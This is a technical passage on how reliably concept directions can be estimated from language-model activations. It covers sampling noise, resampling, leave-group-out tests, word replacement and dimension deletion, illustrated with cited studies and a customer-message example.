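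- If each topic sends one pair to each half, the squared error is 4/16 + 4/16 = 0.5, but the two halves share the topic part, 0.25. The expected cosine is 1.25/1.5 = 0.83.

A vector from 16 new topics, with one pair on each, would agree with either of the second pair of halves at only 1/1.5 = 0.67. Extra messages on old topics help less than messages on new ones because they reduce only the second source of error.

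### A check against 1,036 concepts

Scherbakov and colleagues published cosines at several sample sizes, which can be used to test the formula, though the calculation here is not in their paper. Their vectors from eight stories per pole had cosines of 0.39 to 0.47 with each other. Solving r = 8/(8 + k) for these values gives a noise ratio k between 9 and 12.5. The formula then predicts cosines of 0.91 to 0.93 at 128 stories per pole, the same range they observed. This is a fairly demanding test because k is the only unknown and the second sample is sixteen times the size of the first.

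The larger samples give a lower noise ratio, k. Dividing the 1,000 stories per pole into four separate sets of 250 gave median cosines of 0.988 to 0.990 between the sets, which implies a k of 2.5 to 3. With that k, the formula predicts 0.994 to 0.995 for halves of 500, which again matches the observed values, though going from 250 to 500 is a weaker test. With the earlier k of 9 to 12.5, the cosines between the sets of 250 would have been only 0.95 to 0.97.

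Matching is the likely reason for the change. In the small samples, the researchers drew the stories for each pole independently. In the large ones, they kept each story with its counterpart, which shares its plot, characters, language and genre. The error then depends on the variance of the difference within a pair, which is

T − 2C,

where C is the covariance between the two stories of a pair, summed over coordinates. Whatever a story shares with its counterpart cancels. A fall in k to about a quarter of its value means that roughly three quarters of the variation among stories of one pole also appears in their counterparts. That is plausible for a collection in five languages and ten genres, since the language of a text presumably affects its activations more than whether the hero is honest. By this estimate one matched pair is worth about four unmatched ones. The two noise ratios come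 from different sample sizes, so the estimate depends on the formula holding across the whole range.

Matching did not change the direction the vectors converge on, because the matched and unmatched samples came from the same stories. A researcher who matches examples but ignores the matching when dividing them loses the benefit and will underestimate how reproducible the final vector is.

The noise ratio differs between concepts, and the differences are similar across models. Scherbakov and colleagues averaged the six pairwise cosines between the vectors from the four sets of 250 into one agreement score per concept. The ranking of concepts by this score was nearly the same in all three models, with an average rank correlation of 0.94. Concepts to do with uniformity and diversity converged quickly, while those to do with honour and shame, or with classical moral dilemmas, converged slowly.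 Truthfulness against lying and loyalty against betrayal were in the slowest 5 per cent in every model.

The wording of the stories predicted much of this without using activations. Vectors converged more slowly when the two poles had more similar word frequencies, with a rank correlation of about 0.6 in each model. Poles with similar wording probably have averages close together, which makes |δ|² small and k large in the formula. A liar and an honest person can use much the same words, so a study of deception will probably need more examples than a study of formality.

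Sampling error and sensitivity to presentation were largely unrelated. Concepts that needed more stories did not tend to have vectors that turned more when the researchers changed the prompt around the stories. The correlation between the two measures was at most 0.13 in absolute value in every model.

### Bootstrap and jackknife

In the bootstrap, the researcher draws n examples at random with replacement from the full sample of n, so that some appear more than once and about 37 per cent do not appear at all, and then estimates the vector again. After a thousand such draws, the spread of any statistic across them estimates how much it would vary between real samples. Related examples must be drawn together here too. Said and colleagues computed intervals for their classifiers' accuracy by drawing whole topics 1,000 times, including every pair on a topic whenever that topic was drawn.

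The cosines between bootstrap vectors need care, because two bootstrap samples have many examples in common. Both scatter around the original estimate, which already contains the error e. For difference-in-means vectors, their expected cosine is

c = (n + k) / (n + 2k).

If the two poles do not differ, δ is zero and so is the true cosine between vectors from independent samples, but two bootstrap vectors still have a cosine of about 0.5. Dropping part of the data has a similar effect. The test that Gao and colleagues used drops a random 20 per cent of the examples each time, so any two reduced samples share about 80 per cent of their examples. For difference-in-means vectors, this overlap alone produces a cosine of 0.8.

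Writing f for the cosine that overlap alone produces, one can convert the observed cosine c into the agreement to expect from two independent samples of the full size:

r = (c − f) / (c(1 − f)).

| Observed cosine | Independent agreement, if the samples are bootstrap samples (f = 0.5) | Independent agreement, if each sample drops 20% (f = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
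| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

A cosine of 0.95 after dropping a fifth of the data corresponds to an expected cosine of only 0.79 between the vectors from the first sample and a new one of the same size. The correction is negligible for bootstrap cosines near 1, so it hardly affects those in *Molecules Meet Language*. The conversion holds for difference-in-means vectors. Gao and colleagues use a penalised probe, for which rerunning the test with shuffled labels would measure f directly.

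The jackknife leaves out one unit at a time. Said and colleagues removed each of their fifteen test topics in turn, recomputed the split-half agreement from the remaining fourteen, and combined the results in the formula

SE = √( ((m − 1)/m) · Σ (T₍₋ⱼ₎ − T̄)² ),

where m is the number of topics, T₍₋ⱼ₎ is the statistic without topic j, and T̄ is the mean of those m values. An ordinary variance divides the sum of squares by m − 1. The jackknife multiplies by almost 1 instead, because samples that differ by a single topic give very similar results and their small spread has to be scaled up. In simulations with artificial data, intervals built this way contained the true value between 93.3 and 99.7 per cent of the time, against a target of 95. The individual values are useful too. If the agreement jumps when one topic is missing, that topic deserves a look.

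Said and colleagues kept the chosen layer fixed, so their intervals leave out the uncertainty from choosing it. The intervals also cover only variation among topics like those in the dataset. None of these procedures can show the effect of a kind of text that the sample lacks. Researchers test that effect by leaving out whole languages, genres or sources.

### Random reference examples

In work on images, pictures of a concept such as stripes are usually harder to get than random ones, because someone has to collect and label them. A typical concept in Broden, a widely used collection, has about fifty pictures. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore hold the concept pictures fixed and analyse how the variability of a concept activation vector depends on the number N of random pictures. They measure variability as the variance of the vector, summed over its coordinates.

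For the difference in means, the average of the concept pictures is constant, so all the variability comes from the average of the random pictures. The summed variance is therefore the variance of one random picture divided by N, the number of random pictures.

The proof for probe vectors is longer because they have no such formula. Wenkmann and Garreau consider logistic regression with a penalty on the length of the vector. They assume that the probe vector β_N converges to a limit β_∞ as N grows, that the random pictures lie on all sides of the average concept picture, and that two more technical conditions hold. They show that √N(β_N − β_∞) approaches a normal distribution with a fixed covariance, so the error shrinks as 1/√N and the variance as 1/N. They prove a similar theorem for the hinge loss, which support vector machines use.

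To test the theory they estimated fifty vectors at each of several values of N between 10 and 300, for models of images, tables, text, and images combined with text. They then fitted curves of the form a/N + b to the variability. If the variance falls as 1/N, b should be close to zero. For an intermediate layer of the image network ResNet-50, the fitted curves give these values:

| Estimator | a | b | Variability at N = 10 | Variability at N = 300 |
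|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 7.24 | 0.011 | 0.73 | 0.035 |
| Logistic regression | 7.71 | 0.100 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Hinge loss | 3.01 | 0.488 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

The difference in means follows the 1/N rule closely. Logistic regression follows it less well, and with the hinge loss the variability falls by only about a third when the number of pictures grows thirtyfold. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute slow convergence in some settings to their theorems describing the limit of large N. On their tabular data, the difference in means also had the lowest variability for a given computing time, and Wenkmann and Garreau cite another group's measurement that it runs about 46 times faster than logistic regression. They recommend it, with N as large as is practical, to anyone who needs a stable vector.

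The measure depends on the vector's length as well as its direction, so it compares estimators fairly only if their vectors have similar lengths. The theorem also holds the concept pictures fixed, so it leaves out the sampling error that comes from choosing them. With 50 concept pictures, 1,000 random ones and equal scatter in both groups, the concept pictures contribute 1/50 to the squared error and the random pictures 1/1,000. About 95 per cent of the squared error therefore comes from the concept pictures, and two vectors that share them will agree almost perfectly. In an appendix, Wenkmann and Garreau vary the number of concept pictures instead and find that more of them also make the vector more stable.

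### Why TCAV scores can stay variable

The TCAV score is Kim and colleagues' name for the share of zebra pictures whose zebra score would rise with a small step along v. A picture x counts towards it if the sensitivity

S(x) = g(x)·v,

is positive. Here g(x) is the gradient of the zebra score with respect to the activations. For a fixed picture, S(x) is a fixed linear function of v, so its variance also falls as 1/N. One would expect the TCAV score to settle down as well, but in most of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments its variance fell at first and then levelled off.

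They trace this to borderline pictures, whose gradient is nearly at right angles to the limiting vector. For such a picture, the sensitivity is almost entirely g(x)·e, the dot product of the gradient and the sampling error. A larger N makes this product smaller, but it remains about as likely to be negative as positive, and the score depends only on signs. Suppose that out of 100 zebra pictures, 60 are clearly positive, 20 are clearly negative and 20 are borderline. If the borderline pictures have similar gradients, they all change sign together, because the same vector is used for every picture. The TCAV score is then 0.6 or 0.8 with equal probability, whether N is 100 or 10,000. If their signs varied independently, the standard deviation of the score would be about 0.02 instead of 0.1.

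The sign of a picture's sensitivity stays random however large N gets only if the sensitivity is exactly zero in the limit. If the sensitivity is small but positive, its sign settles once the error is small relative to it. Real scores may therefore become stable at some very large N, but this is little help to someone with a few hundred pictures.

Wenkmann and Garreau show that the mean of s independent scores has a variance proportional to 1/s, so for a fixed stock of random pictures they advise many runs with a modest N in each, the reverse of their advice for the vector itself. They do not discuss a drawback of using a small N. The vector is noisier, more pictures have an unpredictable sign, and the expected score moves towards 0.5, so averaging many such runs can give a reproducible score that understates the effect.

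### Good accuracy with an unstable direction

Classifying stories accurately takes far fewer examples than estimating a stable direction. With eight stories per pole, Scherbakov and colleagues' vectors had a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93 on new stories. AUROC is the probability that a random story from the concept's pole scores higher than a random one from the opposite pole. With 128 stories, the AUROC was 0.985 to 0.997.

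The √r rule explains why eight-story vectors can classify well despite agreeing poorly with one another. An agreement of 0.39 to 0.47 means that each vector has a cosine of about 0.62 to 0.69 with the limiting direction. The averages of the two poles are therefore 62 to 69 per cent as far apart along the noisy vector as along the limiting one. The rest of the vector is unrelated to the concept and adds scatter to the scores, but often not enough to hide a gap of that size.

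AUROC measured with few stories predicts the stability of a concept's vector better than AUROC measured with many. Across the 1,036 concepts, AUROC with eight stories had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.82 with the agreement between the vectors from the sets of 250, so a small pilot can show which concepts will need many examples. At 128 stories, most AUROC values are close to 1, and the correlation falls to between 0.49 and 0.66.

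Said and colleagues compared accuracy and agreement in English, Hausa and Yoruba. Native speakers wrote the Hausa and Yoruba messages without seeing the English ones. The researchers ran the messages through three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 and through AfroLlama, and took the activations at the last token. For each language and model, they split the fifteen test topics into groups of seven and eight (28 and 32 pairs) 100 times and averaged the agreement between the groups. They also trained a probe at the same layer on the ten topics they had used to choose the layer, and tested it on the fifteen test topics.

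| Language | Tokens per word | Split-half agreement across four models | Probe accuracy at the same layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.14 | 0.74–0.87 | 97–100% |
| Hausa | 1.78–2.03 | 0.59–0.76 | 77–87% |
| Yoruba | 2.57–2.95 | 0.10–0.40 | 63–74% |

The smallest Gemma model had the lowest agreement, on Yoruba. Its split-half cosine was 0.101, with a jackknife interval from −0.10 to 0.30, and the probe classified 62.5 per cent of messages correctly, with an interval from 54 to 72 per cent. The model's activations therefore carry some information about mood, but the data do not show that the difference in means has a reproducible direction. With about 30 pairs per half, a cosine of 0.101 corresponds to a noise ratio of about 270. At that ratio, an agreement of 0.9 would require about 2,400 pairs, but this figure is a guess because the interval for the cosine includes zero.

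The result also depends on which topics are used to choose a layer and which are used for testing. Said and colleagues repeated the analysis with twenty different splits of the 25 topics, each with ten for choosing and fifteen for testing. In two splits, every layer failed a check meant to exclude directions that reflect sentence length. In the other eighteen, the agreement for this model and language ranged from −0.117 to 0.275, and the procedure picked twelve different layers. Reporting the agreement from only one split would have implied much more precision than the data support.

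The order of the languages was more stable than the figures. English came first, Hausa second and Yoruba third in all 77 comparisons where all three languages had a usable layer. These comparisons reuse the same messages, so they are not 77 independent confirmations. The order also matches the number of tokens per word, but with only three languages that proves little. Said and colleagues point out that the models' training data also contained different amounts of each language. Three people wrote the messages in each language, each on different topics, so differences between topics may partly be differences between writers.

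In this table accuracy falls along with agreement, and 62.5 per cent is not high. The English probes show more clearly that accuracy can be high while agreement is low. For the smallest Gemma model, the probe was right on 98 per cent of the English messages. Yet when Said and colleagues trained separate probes on the two halves of the test topics, the probe vectors had an agreement of only 0.52, an angle of about 59 degrees. Difference-in-means vectors from the same halves had an agreement of 0.86. The difference in means had the higher agreement in all 23 combinations of model, language and token choice that they could test, and the interval for the difference excluded zero in 17 of them. They had chosen the layers to suit the difference in means and used one penalty strength for every probe, so the advantage may not be the same size in other setups. The higher agreement for the difference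 in means is consistent with what Wenkmann and Garreau found for images.

### Correcting a comparison for noise

Noise also lowers the cosine between vectors for two different things. Suppose the shop estimates one annoyance vector from emails and another from chat messages, and finds a cosine of 0.65. Part of the angle may reflect a real difference between the two kinds of message, and part is sampling error. If R₁ and R₂ are the agreements to expect from two independent samples of the full size, for emails and for chats, then each estimate is longer than its limiting vector by a factor of 1/√R. The product of the two estimates is on average the product of the two limits. It follows that

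observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(R₁R₂).

Dividing by √(R₁R₂) is the correction for attenuation, which Charles Spearman published for correlations in 1904. Suppose the vectors from the two halves of the email data have a cosine of 0.6, and those from the two halves of the chat data have a cosine of 0.8. The Spearman–Brown formula raises these to 0.75 and 0.89, and the square root of their product is 0.82. Dividing the uncorrected cosine between the email and chat vectors, 0.65, by 0.82 gives 0.80. The two limiting directions are then about 37 degrees apart, compared with 49 degrees without the correction.

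The correction assumes that the errors of the two vectors are independent, which fails when the samples are related. When Said and colleagues compared native messages with versions translated into English and back, the observed cosine was higher than √(R₁R₂) in all fifteen cases. For the smallest Gemma model on Hausa, the observed cosine was 0.889 and √(R₁R₂) was 0.814, which would give a corrected cosine of 1.09. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so the errors must have been partly the same, as expected when one set of texts derives from the other.

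Low agreement causes a different problem, because the correction then divides by a small and uncertain number, and a slight change in the estimate of R changes the result a lot. If the split-half cosine is negative, the formula has no meaning, and Said and colleagues leave those cases blank. Even where the assumptions hold, the corrected figure describes noise-free vectors, which researchers don't have. A researcher applying the email vector to chats has to use the noisy vector, for which the relevant cosine is 0.65.

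Psychologists sometimes correct a correlation for unreliability in only one of the two measures. In *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection*, Luongo, Marocco and Milano (2026) scored people's descriptions of their mood along axes that run from words like "sad" to words like "happy", and correlated the scores with clinical questionnaires. They divided each correlation by the square root of the questionnaire's reliability, but didn't correct for the reliability of their own scores because an uncertain estimate of it could have inflated the result. They also report split-half reliabilities, which they calculated by dividing each person's answer in two and scoring both parts along the same axis. A high value shows that the two parts get similar scores. Measuring how far the axis itself would turn would require dividing the words that define it and estimating an axis from each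 half.

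## Leaving out whole kinds of data

Random resampling shows how much a concept vector depends on which examples happened to be in the sample. It cannot reveal a bias that runs through all of them. Suppose the kettle shop receives messages by email and through a web form, and that 80 per cent of the annoyed messages but only 20 per cent of the pleased ones came through the form. Let c be the difference that mood makes to the activations, and f the difference that the form makes, perhaps through a fixed opening line. The difference in means is then

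v = c + (0.8 − 0.2)f = c + 0.6f.

If c and f are perpendicular and equally long, v lies 31 degrees from c. Dropping a random fifth of the messages leaves the proportions about the same, so the new estimate is still close to c + 0.6f. But leaving out every form message gives c alone, which turns the vector by 31 degrees.

The same limit applies to the 1,000 vectors that Zhao and colleagues estimated for each concept. Each vector came from a random draw from one pool of 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative descriptions, all written by GPT-4o. If GPT-4o tends to open the positive descriptions the same way, that pattern affects all 1,000 vectors, and measuring the spread among them won't reveal it.

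### The procedure

A structured removal has four steps.

1. Name a suspected source of bias, such as the web form, one language or a set of words.
2. Remove the examples that have it, or alter them so that they no longer do.
3. Estimate the vector again with the whole recipe, including any tuning.
4. Compare the turn with the turns from many random removals of the same size.

"The same size" means that the control matches the number of messages removed from each pole. If the shop has 100 messages per pole and leaving out the form messages removes 80 annoyed ones and 20 pleased ones, the control must remove 80 annoyed and 20 pleased messages at random. This matters because a vector computed from only 20 annoyed messages is noisy whichever 20 they are. With a noise ratio of 10 and equal scatter in both poles, these random removals alone turn the vector by about 24 degrees. Where messages come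 in related groups, such as several from one customer, the control should remove whole groups too.

Researchers can't remove a bias by leaving out data when the bias coincides with the labels. If every annoyed message came through the form and no pleased one did, removing the form messages would leave no annoyed ones. The researcher then has to delete the opening line from the messages or find some annoyed emails.

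If leaving out a source turns the vector well beyond the random level, the vector depends on that source, but the test doesn't show which of the two vectors is better. A small turn rules out dependence only on the source the researcher thought to remove. A confound that every group shares will remain whichever group is removed.

### Languages, genres and writers

The largest test of this kind uses the 1,036 concepts of Scherbakov and colleagues. Two language models wrote the stories, which cover five languages (English, Mandarin, Russian, Spanish and German) and ten genres, from diaries to memos. Each concept has 1,000 stories per pole, with 200 in each language, 100 in each genre and 500 by each writer. The researchers left out one language, genre or writer at a time, estimated a vector from the rest, and compared it with a vector estimated from the left-out stories alone. The table gives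 the range of the medians for three models.

| Left-out group | Stories per pole, left out and remaining | AUROC on the left-out stories | Cosine between the two vectors | Cosine from sampling noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One language | 200 and 800 | 0.997–0.999 | 0.947–0.959 | 0.991–0.992 |
| One genre | 100 and 900 | 0.999–1.000 | 0.914–0.920 | 0.984–0.986 |
| One writer | 500 and 500 | 0.993–0.998 | 0.865–0.873 | 0.994–0.995 |

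The last column is a calculation that does not appear in their paper. It uses the noise ratio k of 2.5 to 3 for matched stories and the formula for two independent samples of different sizes,

cosine = 1 / √((1 + k/n₁)(1 + k/n₂)).

The writer comparison also has a direct control, in which vectors from random halves of 500 stories had cosines of 0.994 to 0.995 with each other. Dividing the observed cosines by the predicted ones leaves systematic rotations of about 16 degrees for a language, 21 for a genre and 29 for a writer.

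Scherbakov and colleagues controlled for sample size only when comparing accuracy. They trained both vectors on equal numbers of stories (150 per pole for languages, 75 for genres and 375 for writers) and tested them on the same held-out quarter of the group. The median difference in AUROC was zero for languages and genres and at most 0.002 for writers. If the cosines had also come from samples this small, noise alone would have given values of about 0.98 for languages, 0.96 to 0.97 for genres and 0.99 for writers, still well above the observed values.

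The writer therefore matters more than the language, even though the two models worked from the same one-sentence description of each concept. Each model presumably has its own stock ways of showing honesty or cruelty. If we treat the two models as a random sample of possible writers, the noise-corrected cosine of 0.875 means that the part of the vector specific to one writer is about 0.38 times as long as the part shared by all writers. A vector from one writer would then lie about 21 degrees from the shared direction, a vector from two writers 15 degrees, and a vector from ten writers 7 degrees, however many stories each wrote. Two writers are too few for a reliable estimate, but the calculation shows why a few hundred stories from a new model would help more than another thousand from the same one.

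For languages, separate evidence indicates that the turn is systematic. Scherbakov and colleagues took the difference between the activations of the two stories in each matched pair. In all three models, the Mandarin differences could be distinguished from those in the other four languages, with median AUROCs across the concepts of 0.94 to 0.99.

Comparing a group's vector with the vector for the rest of the data is much more sensitive than comparing the pooled vector before and after removing the group. If the groups' vectors are equally long, leaving out one of five languages turns the pooled vector by only about 4 degrees, because four fifths of the stories are in both estimates. Removing 200 stories at random would turn it by only about 1.5 degrees, which suggests that language does affect the direction, even though the cosine after leaving out a language is 0.998.

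### Other datasets and translated texts

Changing the whole dataset is a more drastic test. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained concept activation vectors for 32 concepts in a scene-recognition network, once on pictures from the ADE20k dataset and once on pictures from Pascal. Both sets of vectors classified well, with mean AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.88, but the mean cosine between the two vectors for a concept was only about 0.08. The cosine was 0.27 for "ceiling" and −0.02 for "rock".

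Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the collections' different make-up is the cause. Dogs, for example, appear in 12 per cent of the Pascal pictures but only 0.5 per cent of those in ADE20k. That leaves only about 60 ADE20k pictures of dogs for training, and probe vectors from small samples can disagree badly even when the samples share a source. Without the split-half agreement within each collection, we cannot say how much of the angle is systematic. Their advice to use pictures that resemble the network's training data is sensible either way.

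Said and colleagues made a similar comparison with text and did measure the agreement within each source. They used Hausa and Yoruba messages written by native speakers, plus three translated sets: English messages translated by people, the same English messages translated by machine, and the native messages machine-translated into English and back. They compared each translated set with the native one in fifteen combinations of model, language and token choice.

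| Compared with native messages | Median cosine |
|---|---|
| Human translations from English | 0.338 |
| Machine translations from English | 0.398 |
| Native messages translated into English and back | 0.756 |

The 0.756 is inflated because both vectors in that comparison come from the same messages. For example, an unusually strong complaint about a burnt-out kettle is still unusually strong after the round trip, so it shifts both vectors the same way.

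The two low cosines may partly reflect noise, since agreement within each source was also low. For the human translations, the observed cosine was usually lower than expected from noise, but every interval that Said and colleagues could calculate for the shortfall included zero. The evidence for a systematic turn is stronger for machine translation, where seven of the fifteen intervals excluded zero, though without adjustment for the number of comparisons. In the clearest case, AfroLlama on the last token of Yoruba messages, the cosine expected from noise was 0.57 and the observed value was 0.16. Even there, translation may not be the cause, because the translated messages contain what English writers chose to say on each topic, so the content changes along with the source of the text.

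### Replacing the distinctive words

Matched stories share a plot and characters but not all their words. For example, "sorry" appears in 39 of 200 English stories about admitting an error and in none of the 200 matched stories about hiding one. To test how well words alone separate the poles, Scherbakov and colleagues represented each English story by its counts of single words and two-word phrases, giving less weight to those found in many stories. They computed a difference in means from these counts and tested it on held-out stories. The median AUROC over the 1,036 concepts was 0.986, and 92 per cent of concepts were above 0.90. Removing 107 common function words, such as articles and prepositions, lowered the median only to 0.984. The concepts that scored lower were mostly distinctions of value whose poles use similar language, such as egoism against altruism at 0.72 and truthfulness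 against lying at 0.83.

High accuracy on these stories could therefore come from vocabulary, so the researchers altered the vocabulary and estimated the vectors again. For each of ten concepts, they found the 30 words per pole whose presence most distinguished that pole from the other. They replaced each occurrence of these 60 words, in either pole, with a random choice from ten bland nouns such as "thing", "place" and "matter". As a control, they did the same with 60 other words drawn from those that occurred in at least five stories. The results are for layer 21 of Qwen3-8B, with 200 English stories per pole, and the pattern was similar at the two other layers they tried.

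| Concept | Cosine to original, distinctive words replaced | Cosine to original, other words replaced | AUROC from words alone, without function words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian push | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Universalism | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Legalism | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Self-care | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| AI as co-author | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Self-preservation | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
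| Unit and dimensional analysis | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Empathy for the vulnerable | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Excessive validation | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Trust in government | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The original and re-estimated vectors come from the same stories, so most of the sampling noise cancels and the turn is due to the replaced words. Eight of the ten concept vectors turned by between 11 and 20 degrees, "universalism" by 24 and "utilitarian push" by 39. Word-only accuracy did not predict how far a vector would turn. "Legalism" and "AI as co-author" have perfectly separable vocabularies, but their vectors turned much less than the one for "utilitarian push".

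Scherbakov and colleagues read the result as a sign that most of the vectors capture the concept and not only its characteristic words. The test supports only the narrower claim that most of the ten vectors do not depend on those 60 words. Synonyms, phrases and hundreds of weaker clues remain in the stories, and a word-only classifier might still separate the poles after the replacement. Running that classifier again on the altered stories would show whether it can. The model may also infer a missing word from its context, in which case replacing the word removes less information than it seems to. The control matches the number of different words but not how often they occur, so replacing the distinctive words may have changed more of the text. A stricter test would use control words of the same frequency and keep replacing distinctive words until the word-only classifier did no better than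 chance.

### Changing the presentation

The text around an example is another thing to vary, and here no example has to go. Scherbakov and colleagues passed the same stories to the models in five formats:

- as bare text
- after a description that names both poles
- as a user's message
- as the assistant's reply to a short request for a story
- as the assistant's reply to a request that contains the description

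For Qwen3-8B, the reported average cosines between two formats ranged from 0.918 to 0.972. Part of this variation comes from the model version, because the first two formats were used with the base model and the other three with the version trained to follow instructions. The cosine of 0.949 between bare text and a user's message therefore reflects a change in both model version and presentation. The cosine between the user's message and the plain assistant's reply, which were both used with the same version, was 0.955.

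In the base model, adding the description to bare text turned the vector by about 14 degrees (a cosine similarity of 0.972). The activations at each token of a story depend on everything before it, so a description of honesty and deception may change how the model processes the story that follows, even though the description is the same for both poles and the average covers only the story's own tokens.

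To find which concepts are most sensitive to the chat format, the researchers combined the cosines between the three formats into one score per concept. A score of 1 means that the concept's vector pointed in the same direction in all three. The median score was 0.94 to 0.97, depending on the model. The lowest scores belonged to concepts about how a response is produced or presented. Verbosity against terseness scored 0.89 to 0.93, and mentioning one's training against avoiding the subject scored 0.89 to 0.94. Concepts such as comforting against tormenting, or physical violence against safety, scored 0.97 to 0.98. Twenty-five concepts were among the most sensitive 5 per cent in all three models, compared with fewer than one expected on average if the models' rankings were unrelated.

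The vectors also tended to move together. Ten directions accounted for 71 to 75 per cent of the squared movement across all the concepts, compared with less than 1 per cent if the movements had been random. Scherbakov and colleagues argue that changing the format changes the register, or style, of the text, and that the directions that encode style rotate with it. Formality versus casualness is an exception, because it is clearly a contrast of style but is among their six most stable concepts. Whatever the explanation, a researcher who wants to monitor verbosity in a chatbot's replies should estimate the vector from text in the assistant's turn.

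### The examples with the most influence

All these tests require the researcher to already suspect that the direction depends on a certain kind of data. A researcher with no such suspicion can look for the examples on which the direction depends most and see what they have in common.

For a difference-in-means vector, the effect of a single example follows from simple algebra. If a pole has n examples with mean m, deleting example i changes the mean to (n·m − hᵢ)/(n − 1), which is a move of

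(m − hᵢ)/(n − 1).

The concept vector moves by the same amount, with the sign reversed if the example belongs to the opposite pole. Only the part of the move at right angles to the vector changes its direction. With 100 messages per pole and a noise ratio of 10, deleting a typical message turns the vector by a little over one degree. Deleting a message ten times as far from the mean, perhaps because the customer pasted in a page of tracking data, turns it by about 12 degrees.

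Sets of examples are harder to test because there are so many. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, point out that 400 data points contain over a billion sets of four. At one second per analysis, trying them all would take more than 33 years. They developed a shortcut for economics, where the result is a single number such as the estimated effect of a policy. They give every data point a weight of 1 and calculate how fast the result changes as each weight falls. They then sort the points by this influence score, add up the top scores to predict the effect of dropping those points, and repeat the analysis without them. The worst case is at least as bad as the change found in the repeated analysis, so the search can prove that a result is fragile, though it may miss a worse set.

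Their most striking example is a trial of microcredit in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The estimated effect on business profit was −4.55 dollars a fortnight, with a wide margin of error. Removing one household changed the estimate to +0.40, and removing fifteen changed it to +7.03, which was statistically significant.

Adapting the method to concept vectors takes one change. The obvious number to track is the cosine between the new vector and the original, but this has its maximum, 1, when every weight is 1. Its slope there is zero, so every influence score would be zero as well. Instead, the researcher can choose a direction p at right angles to v and score each example by how far its deletion pushes the vector towards p:

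- for a pleased message, (m₊ − hᵢ)·p
- for an annoyed message, (hᵢ − m₋)·p

Here m₊ and m₋ are the means of the two poles. For a fixed number of deletions from each pole, deleting the highest-scoring messages gives the largest possible push towards p. This is exact for the difference in means. For a probe vector, the scores are approximations that also depend on the curvature of the training loss. They are most accurate when few messages are deleted, according to *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?*, a 2023 paper that applies the method to gene-expression data.

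The choice of p depends on what the researcher suspects. If they suspect message length, p can be a vector for length with its component along v removed, which shows how easily a few messages could tilt the concept vector towards length. Without a specific suspicion, good choices are the directions in which messages vary most within each pole, because a few extreme messages can shift the vector furthest along them. It is worth trying several directions, with both signs, and keeping the set that turns the re-estimated vector most.

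The vector will turn somewhat even if the data are faultless. Suppose the noise ratio is 10, the messages scatter equally in both poles, and scores on p are normally distributed and account for a tenth of the variance within each pole. Dropping the highest-scoring 5 per cent of each pole then turns the vector by about 9 degrees, however many messages there are. Dropping a random 5 per cent turns it by 1.3 degrees with 1,000 messages per pole and 0.13 degrees with 100,000. Broderick and colleagues found in economics that this kind of sensitivity doesn't disappear as the dataset grows, and that ordinary standard errors don't reflect it. The search therefore needs its own reference level, and the researcher can get one by running the search on simulated activations with the same means and covariances. If the real vector turns much further than the simulated one, a few unusual messages have a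 large effect on it.

Broderick and colleagues advise against discarding a result that fails such a test, and suggest making weaker claims about how well it applies to populations that differ from the sample. When the data are text, a researcher can also read the influential examples. They may be duplicates or wrongly labelled, or they may all be of one kind, such as complaints in German about one courier, which the researcher can then leave out in a structured removal. That removal needs newly collected messages, because the search selected the old ones for their effect on this vector.

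## Removing dimensions

The tests so far change the examples and leave the activation space whole. Dimension ablation keeps the examples and removes part of the space. The phrase "removing dimensions" can refer to four operations:

- deleting coordinates: dropping some of the d numbers in every stored activation and estimating the vector from the rest
- deleting outliers or high-variance directions: removing the few coordinates or directions that dominate the size or spread of the activations, then estimating again
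- projecting out the concept vector: removing the vector itself from the stored activations and looking for another direction that separates the poles
- disabling units: fixing some units at an earlier layer of the running network, recording new activations at a later layer, and estimating the vector from those

Disabling units is the only one of these operations that changes what the network computes. The others rework numbers the researcher already has, and for a difference-in-means vector, most of their results follow from simple algebra.

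### Deleting coordinates

Each coordinate of a difference-in-means vector is the difference between two averages of that same coordinate. Deleting other coordinates doesn't affect it, so a new estimate is just the old vector with some entries missing. If zeros fill the gaps, the cosine between the two vectors is

√(squared length kept / original squared length).

Deleting the third coordinate of the vector (2, 0, −1) leaves (2, 0, 0), which has four fifths of the original squared length. The cosine between the two vectors is the square root of that fraction, about 0.89.

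For a dense vector, whose length comes from many coordinates, deleting a random half of them gives a cosine of about 0.71 with the original vector, and deleting a random tenth gives about 0.95. A vector computed from shuffled labels would give the same values. Comparing the two vectors only on the coordinates they share always gives a cosine of 1. None of these figures is evidence about whether the vector would reappear in new data.

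What the test does measure is concentration. If one coordinate holds nearly all of a vector's length, the cosine will be close to 1 or close to 0, depending on whether that coordinate survives. The participation ratio measures concentration directly:

PR(v) = (Σ vᵢ²)² / Σ vᵢ⁴.

The participation ratio (PR) is 1 for a vector with a single nonzero coordinate and d for a vector whose d coordinates all have the same size. For (2, 0, −1) it is 25/17, or about 1.5. It also predicts how much the results of random deletion will vary. If each coordinate has a 50% chance of being kept, the share of squared length kept averages one half, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√PR). At a participation ratio of 100 this is 0.05, so most cosines fall between 0.67 and 0.74. At a ratio of 3 it is 0.29, and the cosine can fall almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

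Scherbakov and colleagues report a median participation ratio (PR) "in the hundreds" at the middle layers of each of their three model families. Activations in these models have about 4,000 coordinates, and a random direction would have a PR of about d/3, or roughly 1,300. The concept vectors are therefore more concentrated than random directions, but they are still spread over many coordinates. The largest coordinate's share of the squared length cannot exceed 1/√PR. At a PR of 100, no coordinate has more than a tenth of the squared length, so deleting any one leaves a vector whose cosine with the original is at least about 0.95.

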